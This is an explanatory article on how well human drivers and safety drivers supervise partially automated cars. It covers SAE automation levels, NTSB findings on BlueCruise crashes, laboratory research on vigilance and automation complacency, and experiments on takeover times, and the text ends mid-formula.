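# Failures of human safety drivers and supervisors of partially automated vehicles

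## Who supervises an automated car, and what each level of automation demands

Many cars can now steer, brake and accelerate by themselves for long stretches of a journey, but nearly all privately owned ones still need somebody to watch the road and step in when the automation makes a mistake. That person can be called a "supervisor", a term that covers both the owner of a car with hands-free motorway driving and the employee behind the wheel of a robotaxi under test. It also covers the user who checks the work of an AI agent, an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks using software tools. Supervised cars are designed on the assumption that the supervisor does this job. If they do not, there may be nothing else to prevent a mistake by the automation from causing a collision.

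### Levels 0 to 5

The usual vocabulary for driving automation comes from SAE International, an engineering society that writes standards for the vehicle industry. Its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines six levels. The levels make more sense as a division of labour, setting out who watches the road and who must act when the system fails, though people often take them for a ranking of how clever the car is.

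| Level | Who steers and controls speed | Who watches the road | Who acts when the system fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: no automation | Person | Person | Person |
| 1: driver assistance | Car does one of the two, person does the other | Person | Person |
| 2: partial automation | Car | Person | Person, at once |
| 3: conditional automation | Car, under set conditions | Car | Person, after a signal from the car |
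| 4: high automation | Car, within set conditions | Car | Car |
| 5: full automation | Car, wherever a person could drive | Car | Car |

The "set conditions" are the roads, speeds and weather for which the manufacturer designed the feature. The car takes over watching the road at Level 3, and SAE International's *Automated Driving*, an early summary chart, has its main dividing line between Levels 2 and 3. The car becomes responsible for coping with a failure only at Level 4. Level 3 is therefore the only level at which the car watches the road but a person who has not been watching has to take over when something fails.

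An automation level applies to the feature engaged at a given moment, so the same car can be at Level 2 on the motorway and at Level 0 after leaving it. The level describes the role the design gives the person, so it is not evidence of what the person actually does. In SAE International's own example, a driver who stops watching the road with cruise control engaged is still the driver, but is neglecting that role. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide to the standard, gives a practical test for the person at the wheel: "If you're expected to pay attention, you're still driving."

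### One motorway trip at Levels 2, 3 and 4

On two nights in early 2024, one in San Antonio and one in Philadelphia, a Ford Mustang Mach-E using BlueCruise, Ford's Level 2 system, hit a stationary car at more than 70 mph (about 113 km/h). Each time, the vehicle in front of the Mach-E had suddenly swerved clear of the stationary car. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates serious transport accidents, reconstructed both crashes in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026). Investigators found no record of braking or steering by either the driver or the system before impact.

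At Level 2 the car steers and controls its speed, and the driver must watch the road the whole time. The car may not brake even for a large object straight ahead. The Mach-E's adaptive cruise control keeps a distance from the vehicle in front, but Ford designed it not to slow down for stationary vehicles at speeds above 65 mph. At long range the sensors can mistake a road sign or a bridge support for a stopped car, and braking suddenly for no reason endangers the traffic behind. The owner's manual warns that the cruise control is not a crash avoidance system. It does not specifically mention the 65 mph rule, as the NTSB pointed out, so even a careful owner could misunderstand what the car would do.

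Automatic emergency braking, a separate safety function that brakes when it detects an imminent collision, might still help. SAE International leaves it out of the levels because it acts only briefly instead of driving continuously, and a car at any level may have it. On the Mach-E, it needs high confidence from camera and radar data together. Ford's representatives told the NTSB they would not expect the current generation of such systems to reach that confidence for a stationary target when high speed, darkness and the manoeuvres of nearby vehicles combine. So on this trip the driver is the main defence, and quite possibly the only one.

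A driver monitoring system uses sensors and software to assess whether the driver is attentive and issues warnings if not. The Mach-E has a camera on the steering column that tracks the driver's gaze and head position, and the first alert comes after the driver has looked away from the road ahead for five continuous seconds. At 70 mph, the car travels about 155 metres in that time. The alert is based only on where the driver is looking and does not identify the stationary car, so a driver who looks up must still find the hazard and work out what to do.

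On the same trip at Level 3, the automation is initially responsible for responding to the stationary car. The system does all the driving under its set conditions, including detecting and responding to obstacles, and the person may meanwhile read or watch a film. Kelley Blue Book's *Level 3 Autonomy in a Car Quick Facts* describes this person as a backstop, whereas the Level 2 driver is a monitor. If the car meets a situation outside its conditions, it issues a takeover request, the signal that the person must resume driving (UN rules call it a transition demand). An earlier edition of the standard (SAE International, 2016) gave the example of a traffic-jam feature that comes upon a crash scene it cannot get past. The feature issues a request, and the user takes over and steers around the wreckage.

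Whether a person can take over safely depends on the time budget and the takeover time. The time budget runs from the takeover request to the moment when the automation can no longer handle the situation. The takeover time runs from the request, or from the critical event if there was no request, to the person's first deliberate driving action. It must be shorter than the time budget by enough seconds for the person to brake or change lane properly.

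Limiting a system to lower speeds makes it less useful but gives the person more time to take over. If the system recognises a problem 250 metres ahead and the car does not slow down, the person has about 8 seconds before reaching it at 70 mph, about 9.5 seconds at 95 km/h, and 15 seconds at 60 km/h. According to an April 2026 market analysis by S&P Global, the German Level 3 systems worked only up to 60 km/h until recently, and Mercedes-Benz later raised its limit in Germany to 95 km/h.

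If the person ignores the request to take over, a Level 3 car performs what is called a minimal risk manoeuvre by itself. SAE International gives the example of stopping in the lane. This is much better than driving on blind, but a car stopped in a motorway lane at night is also a hazard, like the one at the start of this trip.

At Level 4 nobody has to do anything. The car deals with the stationary vehicle, and if its own equipment fails, it brings itself to safety, even if a passenger is asleep. The 2016 edition describes a driverless city vehicle that has a system failure, turns on its hazard lights, moves to the shoulder, parks and summons help.

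### Three people at the wheel

The owner of a Level 2 car is by far the most common supervisor. Xinhua's *Chinese smart cars accelerate from test track to commercial competition* (2026) reported that 70.5 percent of new passenger vehicles in China had Level 2 functions by July 2026. The owner bought the system as a convenience and has usually had no training in supervising it. They must notice both hazards on the road and signs that the car is not going to deal with them. *Levels of Automation*, from the American carmakers' trade association, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, requires the driver to be ready to take control "with or without warning". If the owner does nothing, the car continues as its software directs, and on the trip above it would hit the back of the stationary car unless the emergency braking worked.

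The Level 3 user has a narrower job. They need not look for stopped cars, but they must stay awake, remain in the driver's seat and respond to a takeover request. The length of the request is their time budget for taking over, and if they do nothing, the car performs a minimal risk manoeuvre. Taking over is hard at first because somebody absorbed in a film has to find out where the other vehicles are and why the car has signalled before they can choose a sensible action.

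A paid safety driver, whom US investigators call a "vehicle operator", sits in a vehicle under test and intervenes when it errs. The developer may well have designed the vehicle for Level 4, which needs no human at all, and the vehicle keeps that label throughout its trials because SAE International assigns roles according to design. But the trials test whether the design works. Until the developer knows, the safety driver has to assume that it might not, and so has to perform what is in practice the Level 2 task of watching the road the whole time, ready to take control.

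The resemblance extends to warnings. An automated system can issue a takeover request only for trouble it has detected. If test software fails to recognise a stationary car, or classifies it as harmless, it gives no warning, and the safety driver learns of the error only by watching the road and noticing that the vehicle is not slowing down. Even then, it is unclear when to intervene, because for a second or so a vehicle that will brake later than a person would looks the same as one that will not brake at all. Intervening at every doubt spoils the test, but waiting leaves less distance in which to avoid a collision. If the safety driver does nothing, only a separate emergency braking system can prevent the collision, and only if the developer has left it switched on. An Uber test vehicle with a safety driver at the wheel killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018.

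An employer can train safety drivers, limit their hours, forbid telephones and put a second person in the car. A carmaker can do none of this with the people who buy its cars. But a test vehicle may drive through junctions and among pedestrians, where a motorway system would never operate, and the safety driver has to supervise it for a whole shift. Neither the safety driver nor the owner can be assumed in advance to supervise better.

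### What is on sale in late 2026

Most of the driving automation people can buy is Level 2, even when its name suggests more. Kelley Blue Book lists Ford's BlueCruise, General Motors' Super Cruise and Tesla's Autopilot as Level 2 systems. Tesla calls its more ambitious system Full Self-Driving (Supervised) in the United States and Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe, where it changed the name after Germany called the old one misleading (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback*). Owners must still supervise it. Tesla now aims to offer unsupervised driving in customers' cars in the second quarter of 2027, but only within the zones of its own robotaxi service (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones*).

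Carmakers also advertise "Level 2+" and "Level 2++". SAE International has no such levels, and the driver's duty is the same as at Level 2. Examples include BMW's Motorway Assistant, which allows hands-off driving at up to 130 km/h, and Mercedes-Benz's MB.Drive Assist Pro, which can follow a route from one address to another through city streets. Bierenkoven's *I Tried Mercedes' New Hands-Free Driving Tech. It Nearly Drove Me Everywhere* gives December 2026 as the start of early access to the Mercedes system for selected owners in California, with the rest of the United States to follow in spring 2027.

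Few cars operate at Level 3. Mercedes-Benz and BMW both sold Level 3 systems but have abandoned the level for now, the German trade magazine Autohaus reported in November 2026 (*Autonome Auto-Zukunft*). China approved its first two Level 3 models in December 2025. Xinhua described one of them, the Arcfox AlphaS, as running in a pilot fleet on designated routes such as the Beijing Daxing Airport Expressway. Volkswagen received a Level 3 permit in the Chinese city of Hefei in October 2026, but it covers road tests and does not allow the company to sell Level 3 cars (Lambert, 2026, *Volkswagen gets L3 autonomous driving test permit in China, eyes 2027*).

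The public can ride in Level 4 cars but cannot buy them, and nobody sells a Level 5 car. In November, Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News*, described the robotaxi company Waymo as scaling toward 20,000 vehicles. Walford's December round-up reported that a driverless service had recently opened on the Las Vegas Strip.

### Four questions for the evidence

Whether human supervision "works" is really several questions, and a study that answers one of them may have little bearing on the others.

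Psychologists have terms for two ways in which people might stop watching an automated system. The vigilance decrement is the decline over time in a person's detection of rare signals, and it can affect someone who is trying hard. Automation complacency means checking the system too little, typically because it seldom fails. Measures that reduce tiredness may not correct this misplaced trust.

Drivers are allowed to look away from the road at Level 3, and some do so at Level 2 without permission. Whether they can recover in time depends on both how quickly they take over and how well they then drive, because even a swerve into an occupied lane can count as a fast takeover.

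Cameras used to enforce attention measure where the driver's eyes point, which is only a proxy for what the driver has understood, and can be a poor one. In the two Ford crashes, the NTSB found that a brief glance at the road could reset the distraction timer, and that the system could not distinguish looking at the road from looking at a phone held up in front of the road.

A supervised car might crash less than an ordinary one even if its supervisors fail often, as long as the automation prevents more mistakes than they let through. The reverse is also possible. The only way to tell which is safer overall is to compare crash rates for similar drivers on the same kinds of road, in cars that all have automatic emergency braking.

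## Laboratory evidence on watching machines that rarely fail

During the Second World War, aircrews on long flights over the Bay of Biscay watched radar screens for blips that indicated German U-boats. The observers were well trained and motivated, but they missed more blips the longer they watched, according to *Workload Transition*, a book on crews whose work suddenly changes from quiet to busy. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem. Researchers usually trace the study of this decline, called the vigilance decrement, to the experiments Mackworth published in 1948.

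### The clock test

Mackworth's "clock" was a blank dial with a single pointer that moved round in small jumps, one a second, and occasionally jumped twice the usual distance. An observer watched it alone for two hours and was supposed to press a key after each double jump. Observers missed about 15 percent of the double jumps in the first half-hour and roughly a quarter in each half-hour after that.

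Psychologists disagree about why attention declines during a long watch. Some think monotony lowers the observer's alertness. Grier and colleagues (2003) favour the view that watching for rare signals is hard work and gradually drains the capacity for attention. They cite studies in which people reported more fatigue, restlessness and headaches as the watch went on, which would be surprising if those people were merely idling. If that view is right, telling a driver to concentrate harder will not help for long.

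Observers in the clock test had no automation to rely on, so the test can show that attention declines but not whether people check less because they trust a machine to do the job.

### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, made the classic case against relying on human monitors in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). The paper is mainly about industrial process plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits.

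The argument starts with a designer who considers the human operator unreliable and so automates as much of the work as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer cannot work out how to automate, which in practice are checking that the automation is working and taking over when it is not.

Taking over requires skills that the operator no longer practises. An experienced operator brings a plant to a new setting with few adjustments, while a novice overshoots and has to correct. Someone who has spent years watching the automation may have become a novice again. They will also probably be taking over because something has gone wrong, which requires more skill than usual.

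The operator also lacks a sense of what is happening at that moment. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has to act at once must make decisions with very little information.

Bainbridge concluded from Mackworth's work that even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching effectively for more than about half an hour if very little happens. An alarm can detect problems instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working. Requiring the operator to keep a log does not ensure attention, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

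Checking a computer's decisions poses a deeper problem. The plant's owners installed the computer because it decides faster and better than a person, using more information. The operator cannot follow its decisions in real time, and if human judgement was not good enough to make them, it is unclear why it should be good enough to overrule them. Bainbridge called checking them "an impossible task". Ironically, the most successful systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, may need the most spending on operator training.

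Bainbridge reported no new experiment, and one of the premises is too strong. Mackworth's observers missed more signals after half an hour but still caught roughly three-quarters of them. Bainbridge's point about checking the machine's decisions also applies less to cars than to chemical plants, since a driver can see the lane and traffic directly and judge whether the car is responding sensibly. The points about lost skill and missing context apply better to cars.

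Bainbridge advised that failures that develop within a few seconds need a reliable automatic response, and that if this is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the system. A stationary car that comes into view of a driver travelling at 70 mph is a hazard of this kind. Three decades later, Baxter and colleagues reconsidered her argument in *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* and found that technology had become faster and more reliable but that the ironies remained.

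### A radar aid that missed two conflicts in two hours

An early attempt to produce complacency in the laboratory mostly failed. In *A Comparison of Detection Efficiency on an Air Traffic Control Monitoring Task* (Thackray and Touchstone, 1989), 40 students watched a simulated radar display of 16 aircraft for two hours. Occasionally two aircraft on the same flight path showed the same altitude, which students could spot only by comparing the numbers on the screen. Half the students had a computer aid that pointed out these cases. The researchers warned them that the aid would miss a few, and it missed two, one in the first half-hour and one near the end.

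The students with the aid caught 35 of the 40 conflicts it missed (two for each of 20 students), and the students without an aid caught 36 of the same 40. Thackray and Touchstone had expected the students with the aid to come to depend on it and overlook these conflicts.

However, the students using the aid took longer to notice the first conflict it missed, 28 seconds on average compared with 14 for the unaided students. By the end the times were 26 and 24 seconds, a difference that was not statistically significant. The gap had closed mainly because the unaided students had slowed down. Each conflict stayed on the screen for up to 90 seconds, so a slow response still counted as a detection. On the road a response that slow might come too late, because a car at 70 mph travels about 440 metres in the extra 14 seconds.

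### Adding other work

The students in that study only had to watch the radar display. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, gave their subjects more to do. Forty people took part in two experiments, using a flight simulation on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. In the multi-task version, they kept a marker on a target by hand, managed the fuel supply, and watched a set of gauges. An automated routine was supposed to detect malfunctions on the gauges, and the subjects had to step in when it missed one.

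The researchers varied the routine's reliability. For some subjects, it detected a constant share of the malfunctions, either high (about 87 percent) or low (about 56 percent). For others, the share alternated between high and low every ten minutes.

After about 20 minutes, people with constant automation detected roughly a third of its failures, while people with variable automation detected around four in five. Parasuraman and colleagues presented this as the first empirical evidence of how complacency affects performance.

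They also tested people who had only the gauges to watch. These people detected failures very efficiently, regardless of how reliable the automation was. The failures were therefore easy enough to see, but people missed them when they had other work to do and the automation's performance had been steady.

The automation's predictability seems to have mattered at least as much as its quality in the experiment. The constant group included people whose automation missed nearly half of all malfunctions, so the results do not quite show that excellent automation makes people careless.

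Bainbridge had already rejected one possible remedy, making a machine fail on purpose from time to time to keep people alert, arguing that operators would stop trusting the system. In *Effects of Shifts in the Level of Automation on Operator Performance*, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues discuss a gentler proposal called adaptive automation, in which the division of work between person and machine changes with circumstances.

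People may also monitor poorly when they have nothing else to do. Casner and Schooler studied pilots doing airline-style monitoring, according to UC Santa Barbara. Other cockpit tasks sometimes caused the pilots to miss important events. But when nothing interrupted them, their minds wandered, and when asked, they admitted to thinking about something unrelated up to 50 percent of the time. Half an hour of watching gauges that malfunction every minute or so may be too short and too eventful for people's minds to wander.

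### Complacency as a matter of attention

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the research and explained complacency as a way of dividing limited attention. When several tasks compete, people give more attention to those they must do by hand and less to the one the machine is handling. On this account, complacency appears mainly when people have something else to attend to, which fits both the failure to find much complacency with a single radar display and the strong effect in the flight simulation.

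Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency in both experts and beginners, and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it. A new owner who is careless about watching a car may therefore not improve just by driving it more.

Complacency is different from boredom, which is a feeling people can have while still checking properly. In the radar experiment, students' boredom roughly doubled over the two hours whether or not they had the aid, so boredom cannot explain why those with the aid were slower to notice its first miss.

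Complacency and boredom may be related as personality traits. *Nothing Can Go Wrong* (Gawron, 2019) describes an experiment by Prinzel and colleagues in which 40 students filled in questionnaires on their potential for complacency, proneness to boredom and everyday lapses of attention. Complacency scores had correlations of about 0.6 with boredom and 0.7 with lapses. Students with high complacency scores were worse at monitoring the automation, but also at a tracking task they did entirely by hand. The complacency questionnaire may therefore partly measure general absent-mindedness, so using it to select safety drivers would be risky.

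Automation bias means giving too much weight to what an automated aid indicates, or fails to indicate. It leads to errors of omission, such as not braking because no warning has sounded, and errors of commission, such as changing lanes because the display wrongly shows a gap. Complacency concerns how well a person checks the machine before making such a decision. Parasuraman and Manzey think the two overlap and that attention is central to both. They report that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias.

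Situation awareness is a person's knowledge of what is happening around them. The human-factors researcher Mica Endsley divides it into perceiving things, understanding what they mean, and projecting what will happen next. A driver might see brake lights, realise that the traffic has stopped, and foresee that their car will not slow down in time. Drivers can lose situation awareness through complacency, but also because of fog, a poor display or a misunderstanding of how the system works.

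Jones and Endsley analysed the causes of such losses in 143 aviation incidents reported between 1986 and 1992. The biggest problem was failure to monitor, most often because of distraction by another task. Gawron gives the example of an Eastern Air Lines jet that crashed near Miami in 1972 after the crew became preoccupied with a landing-gear light and did not notice they were descending. It may be more useful to ask why nobody had the job of watching the altitude than to call the crew complacent.

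### When checking less is the sensible choice

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected in 2000 to calling people complacent because they miss failures. "To claim that behaviour is complacent is to blame the operator", they wrote, when the fault may lie in the design of the system (quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*). Someone with several things to watch cannot look at them all at once, so it makes sense to look least often at whatever is least likely to need attention. Some failures will then occur between looks. To establish complacency, a researcher therefore has to show that the person checked less often than an ideal observer would have, not just that they detected few failures.

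The cost of checking can be set against the expected loss in a simple formula. Suppose failures begin at an average rate of *f* per second, and a person who notices one within *w* seconds can still correct it. A single check then has a chance of about *f* × *w* of finding a correctable failure. If finding it prevents a loss of *L*, and the check costs *c* in time and attention, checking is worthwhile only if:

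*f* × *w* × *L* > *c*

Suppose, for illustration, that a check takes 1 unit of effort, a crash does harm equivalent to 1 million units, and a failure remains correctable for 5 seconds. If the machine fails once in 100 hours, each check prevents about 14 units of harm on average, so checking is well worth the effort. If it fails once in 10,000 hours, each check prevents only about 0.14 units, so an ideal observer would attend to something else and miss nearly every failure.

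Other researchers have built the same idea into formal models. *Multitasking in Driving as Optimal Adaptation* (Jokinen and colleagues, 2021) models drivers as dividing their attention between the road and tasks inside the car as well as their mental limits allow. *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams* (Kaza, Le Ny and Mahajan, 2025) models an automated classifier that can refer cases to a person. In the model, the person performs worse as the workload rises. For any given workload, the classifier should refer the cases where a human decision would most reduce the expected loss. A car's supervisor gets no such referral when the car fails to recognise a hazard.

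Bagheri and Jamieson applied the objection to data from an earlier experiment. In *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, they calculated the best checking strategy for a multi-task flight simulation and compared it with what participants had done. Under their cost function, the best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was. Participants using constant, highly reliable automation strayed further from it than others did, but they moved closer to it over time, whereas growing complacency should have taken them further away. Optimal checking alone therefore does not explain the low detection rates, and complacency does not explain them well either.

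Moray and Inagaki's objection is a good reason to be careful about blaming supervisors, but a much weaker reason to think their supervision is safe. The driver decides how much a check is worth, but other people may bear much of the loss in a crash, so a level of checking that suits the driver may be too low for everyone else.

The driver also has to guess the failure rate, and ordinary experience is a poor guide. A car that fails on one trip in 100 still has about a 13 percent chance of completing 200 trips without a failure, so its driver could easily think it far more reliable than it is. Even if the driver estimates the rate correctly and it is sensible to stop checking, nobody is watching the road once they stop.

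### Reliability multiplied by detection

How much that matters depends on how reliable the car has become. If every missed failure causes harm, the rate of harm is the failure rate multiplied by the share of failures the supervisor misses. The figures in the table are illustrative, not estimates for any real car.

| Machine fails on | Supervisor catches | Failures caught per 1,000 trips | Harms per 1,000 trips |
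|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trip in 100 | 90% | 9 | 1 |
| 1 trip in 1,000 | 20% | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 1 trip in 500 | 20% | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| 1 trip in 1,000 | 90% | 0.9 | 0.1 |

The first two rows show that a machine can become safer overall while its supervisor becomes much worse at catching failures. Failures fall by a factor of ten and the supervisor catches 20 percent of them instead of 90 percent, but harm still falls from 1 to 0.8 per 1,000 trips. If the supervisor of the more reliable machine caught nothing, harm would be 1 per 1,000 trips, the same as with the less reliable machine.

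A smaller improvement in the machine might not be enough to reduce harm. In the third row, the machine fails a fifth as often as in the first row, but harm rises to 1.6 per 1,000 trips because the supervisor misses a much larger share of the failures.

The last row shows what a manufacturer might predict if it tested supervisors on an unreliable prototype and assumed they would do as well with the finished product. If supervisors of the finished product caught 20 percent of failures, the harm would be eight times what the manufacturer predicted. Detection rates are therefore hard to use in a safety case unless the people tested have experienced roughly the failure rate that real users will.

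### From gauges to motorways

The automation in these experiments failed far more often than it does in a modern car. Even the more reliable routine in the flight simulation missed about one malfunction in eight, and the radar aid missed two conflicts in two hours. A car owner might drive for months without seeing a dangerous failure, so real drivers could be considerably worse than the participants at noticing one. On the other hand, the students were in no danger if they missed a faulty gauge, whereas fear of a crash may keep drivers more attentive, at least while the system is new to them.

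The flight simulation also required people to do other tasks. It can therefore show what happens when a supervisor's attention is divided, but finding out how often drivers choose to divide it requires observing them on real roads. The NTSB drew on research into automation complacency when it investigated the Tempe crash. That research helps explain how a safety driver could fail to watch the road, but a laboratory detection rate does not give the probability that a particular driver would miss a particular pedestrian.

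After noticing a failure, the subjects also had a simpler task than a driver does. They only had to press a few buttons, while a driver has to brake or steer clear in the time left.

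## Experiments on how fast drivers take back control

Takeover experiments measure how long drivers need to start driving again when the automation reaches its limit, and how well they then drive. Most of these experiments simulate Level 3 automation. Takeover times average between two and three seconds, but the average depends on how much time the experimenter allowed, and it doesn't show how long the slowest drivers took.

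### A takeover study step by step

In a typical experiment, the participant first practises switching the automation on and off in a simulator. The simulated car then drives itself along a motorway, often at more than 100 km/h. The experimenter draws the participant's attention away from the road with another task, such as reading a magazine or playing a game on a tablet. After a while, the car issues a takeover request with a tone and a symbol on the dashboard. A crashed car blocks the lane a few seconds ahead, and the participant has to brake or steer around it before the time budget runs out.

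Drivers take back control in stages, which researchers often time separately. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, list the moments when the eyes reach the road, when the hands reach the wheel, and when the driver first intervenes. Many researchers count an intervention only when the driver turns the wheel by more than 2 degrees or presses the brake pedal by more than 10 percent, to exclude accidental movements. Others accept any input, or the press of a button that switches the automation off, so takeover times from different experiments are not always comparable.

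Researchers infer when a driver understands the traffic again from behaviour such as checking the mirrors before changing lane, because no sensor can detect that moment. They also measure how hard the participant braked or swerved and how close the car came to the obstacle. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* cites an experiment by Gruden and colleagues in which some drivers pressed the brake, which counts as taking over if only takeover time is measured, but could do nothing else to prevent a collision.

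Circumstances also affect some stages of a takeover more than others. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, cites two experiments in which the time drivers took to get their hands and feet ready hardly changed from one situation to another. If that holds generally, most of the difference between an easy takeover and a hard one comes from working out what to do.

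### What 129 experiments found

Zhang and colleagues gathered 129 experiments with 4,556 participants. These yielded 520 average takeover times, because most experiments tested several conditions. Only five of the experiments used a real car.

The 520 averages had a mean of 2.72 seconds but ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. In one experiment near the low end, participants had to brake when a conspicuous red stop sign appeared, and took 0.87 seconds on average. In another near the high end, participants had a 60-second countdown and took nearly 20 seconds.

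Zhang and colleagues analysed the data in three ways. First, they compared pairs of conditions within the same experiment, such as drivers with and without a tablet in their hands. This gives the best evidence of cause and effect, but each comparison used at most 17 experiments. Second, they looked for correlations across all 520 averages, which uses more data but can mislead because the experiments differ in many ways. Third, they fitted a statistical model that estimated the effects of several factors together and allowed each experiment its own baseline.

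| Comparison within the same experiment | Average change in takeover time |
|---|---|
| Long time budget instead of a short one | +1.35 s |
| Holding a device, compared with not holding one | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand, compared with staying alert | +1.19 s |
| Watching or reading something hands-free, compared with no task | +0.29 s |
| Takeover request, compared with none | −0.58 s |
| Second takeover, compared with the first | −1.00 s |
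| Request by sound or vibration, compared with a purely visual one | −1.41 s |

The figures for closed eyes and for sound or vibration come from five or fewer experiments each, so they are less certain than the others. In all three analyses, drivers took over faster in urgent situations and more slowly when they were holding something. Zhang and colleagues concluded that drivers should not use handheld devices if an urgent takeover is possible, and that a screen mounted in the car might be safer.

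The statistical model works with logarithms, so its factors multiply. It starts from an urgent Level 3 takeover, with at most 8 seconds to a collision, after a hands-free visual task and an audible request. With no other traffic to consider, the model predicts 2.15 seconds. A device in the hand multiplies this by 1.26, low urgency by 1.59, and traffic that the driver must take into account by 1.20. With all three:

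2.15 s × 1.26 × 1.59 × 1.20 ≈ 5.2 s

This is still only an average for a group, and individual drivers will be well above and below it.

Age seemed to make little difference. Older groups were somewhat slower across the whole collection, but the correlation was weak (0.22) and disappeared in the statistical model. Six experiments that compared age groups directly, in one case people averaging 20 and 70 years old, also showed no clear effect. Older drivers may react more slowly but make up for it by taking over promptly out of caution or by becoming less absorbed in the other task. The question is not settled, as Liang and colleagues cite one experiment in which older drivers were slower and another in which they were not.

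Practice mattered more, with drivers responding about a second faster at their second takeover than at their first. In 92 of the 129 experiments, the same people went through more than one condition, so many of the published averages include practised takeovers. The overall average takeover time is probably too low for a car owner who meets a first emergency after months of uneventful driving, because that person is more like a participant at the first takeover.

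The averages also understate how long drivers need to take over, because they leave out participants who never did and so have no takeover time.

### Why drivers take longer when they have longer

Drivers tend to take back control more slowly when they have a longer time budget. An earlier version of the review, by Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), tabulates several experiments that varied the budget. In one by Gold and colleagues, drivers took 2.10 seconds on average with a 5-second budget and 2.89 seconds with a 7-second budget. In another, by Wu and colleagues, the averages were 2.07, 2.98 and 3.47 seconds for budgets of 3, 7 and 11 seconds. With 15 seconds the average fell to 3.08 seconds, so a longer budget does not always slow drivers down.

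The likely reason is that drivers use spare time to check the mirrors, adjust the seat and put away whatever they were holding before they touch the controls. Zhang and colleagues cite a distinction from research on ordinary braking between how fast drivers can respond and how fast they think they need to. An average takeover time reflects both. People may therefore not need the 20 seconds they averaged under a 60-second countdown, and a 3-second budget may be too short even if the average in an emergency is 2 seconds.

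Zhang and colleagues cite several experiments in which drivers with little time or a heavy mental load took over quickly but braked or steered dangerously hard. They also warn against using their average takeover times to set a safe time budget or to estimate the likelihood of a crash, which depends on the slowest responses.

### How much time to allow

Researchers have often used a time budget of 7 seconds, following Gold and colleagues, who nevertheless found that drivers had poor situation awareness with that budget. Researchers whose experiments are included in the 2025 version of the review recommended budgets ranging from 5 to 15 seconds. They studied different situations and used different criteria. Some wanted a takeover that was safe and efficient, while others asked participants what they preferred. In one study, older people preferred 45 seconds to 15.

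Liang and colleagues propose that the car should adapt the budget to the driver. It would predict the takeover time and add a buffer:

time budget = predicted takeover time + buffer

If the buffer is negative, the driver runs out of time. A larger buffer makes the takeover safer and more comfortable up to a point, but they think the outcome eventually gets worse, because a driver may lose alertness or dismiss a very early request as a false alarm. They describe this as an inverted U but have not worked out where it peaks. The case against short budgets seems stronger than the case against long ones, since some of the research they cite found only that extra time stopped making takeovers safer.

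An adaptive time budget also requires the car to identify the problem early enough. The car can use a map to predict where a stretch of motorway that permits automation will end, and so give a driver who is reading an extra half-minute. For a stationary car ahead, the range of its sensors limits how early it can warn the driver, even if it expects a slow response.

### Takeovers with no deadline

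Many takeovers from a Level 3 car would be routine, such as those before a motorway exit. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, studied these in a simulator at the University of Southampton. Twenty-six people drove at 70 mph while the car prompted them every 30 to 45 seconds to take control or give it back. They were told to comply only when they felt it was safe.

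Eriksson's thesis, *Control Transitions in Highly Automated Driving*, gives a median takeover time of 4.57 seconds when participants had no other task and 6.06 seconds when they were reading *National Geographic*. The fastest takeover took just under 2 seconds. The slowest took 25.75 seconds, by a driver who had no other task.

The participants had to press a button on a tablet in the centre console, which may have added some time. They were also free to wait until they felt safe, so the long times do not mean that they could not have responded faster. The car never forced a takeover, but Eriksson suggested that participants may have felt hurried because they were unsure how long it could drive without them. The results show how widely response times vary when drivers choose when to take over. In the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017),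 Stanton said that the challenge for designers was "accommodating the full range of response times".

In a follow-up, 12 people drove a Tesla Model S on Autopilot on the M40 and M42 motorways in England, with a safety driver in the passenger seat. They received the same kind of request from a tablet beside the instruments. This time the median takeover took 3.08 seconds and the slowest 15.41 seconds. Real traffic may have made people quicker, but the Tesla drivers had also received extra training and could take over with the brake, the steering wheel or a stalk, which may have affected their times.

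Eriksson argued that the simulator was still a valid guide to relative differences, because takeover times in the simulator and on the road had a correlation of 0.97. However, the analysis sorted each set of times from fastest to slowest before comparing them, and almost any two sets of takeover times would correlate strongly after that. The result shows that both settings produced many quick takeovers and a few very slow ones, but not that a driver who is slow in the simulator will be slow on the road.

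### Ten seconds at three speeds

The table converts takeover times into the distance a car covers at a constant speed before the driver acts. It also includes a time budget of ten seconds, the minimum that UN Regulation No. 157 requires of Level 3 cars.

| Time after the request | 60 km/h | 95 km/h | 130 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 s (fastest takeover in the Tesla trial) | 20 m | 32 m | 43 m |
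| 2.7 s (average in Zhang and colleagues) | 45 m | 71 m | 98 m |
| 6.1 s (median while reading, with no deadline) | 102 m | 161 m | 220 m |
| 10 s (time budget) | 167 m | 264 m | 361 m |
| 15.4 s (slowest takeover in the Tesla trial) | 257 m | 406 m | 556 m |

The average driver uses about a quarter of the budget at any speed. But the driver must also have room to stop, and braking takes longer from a higher speed. If the car reaches an obstacle after a time budget *T*, is travelling at speed *v*, and can brake at a rate *a*, the driver must start braking no later than:

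*T* − *v* / (2*a*)

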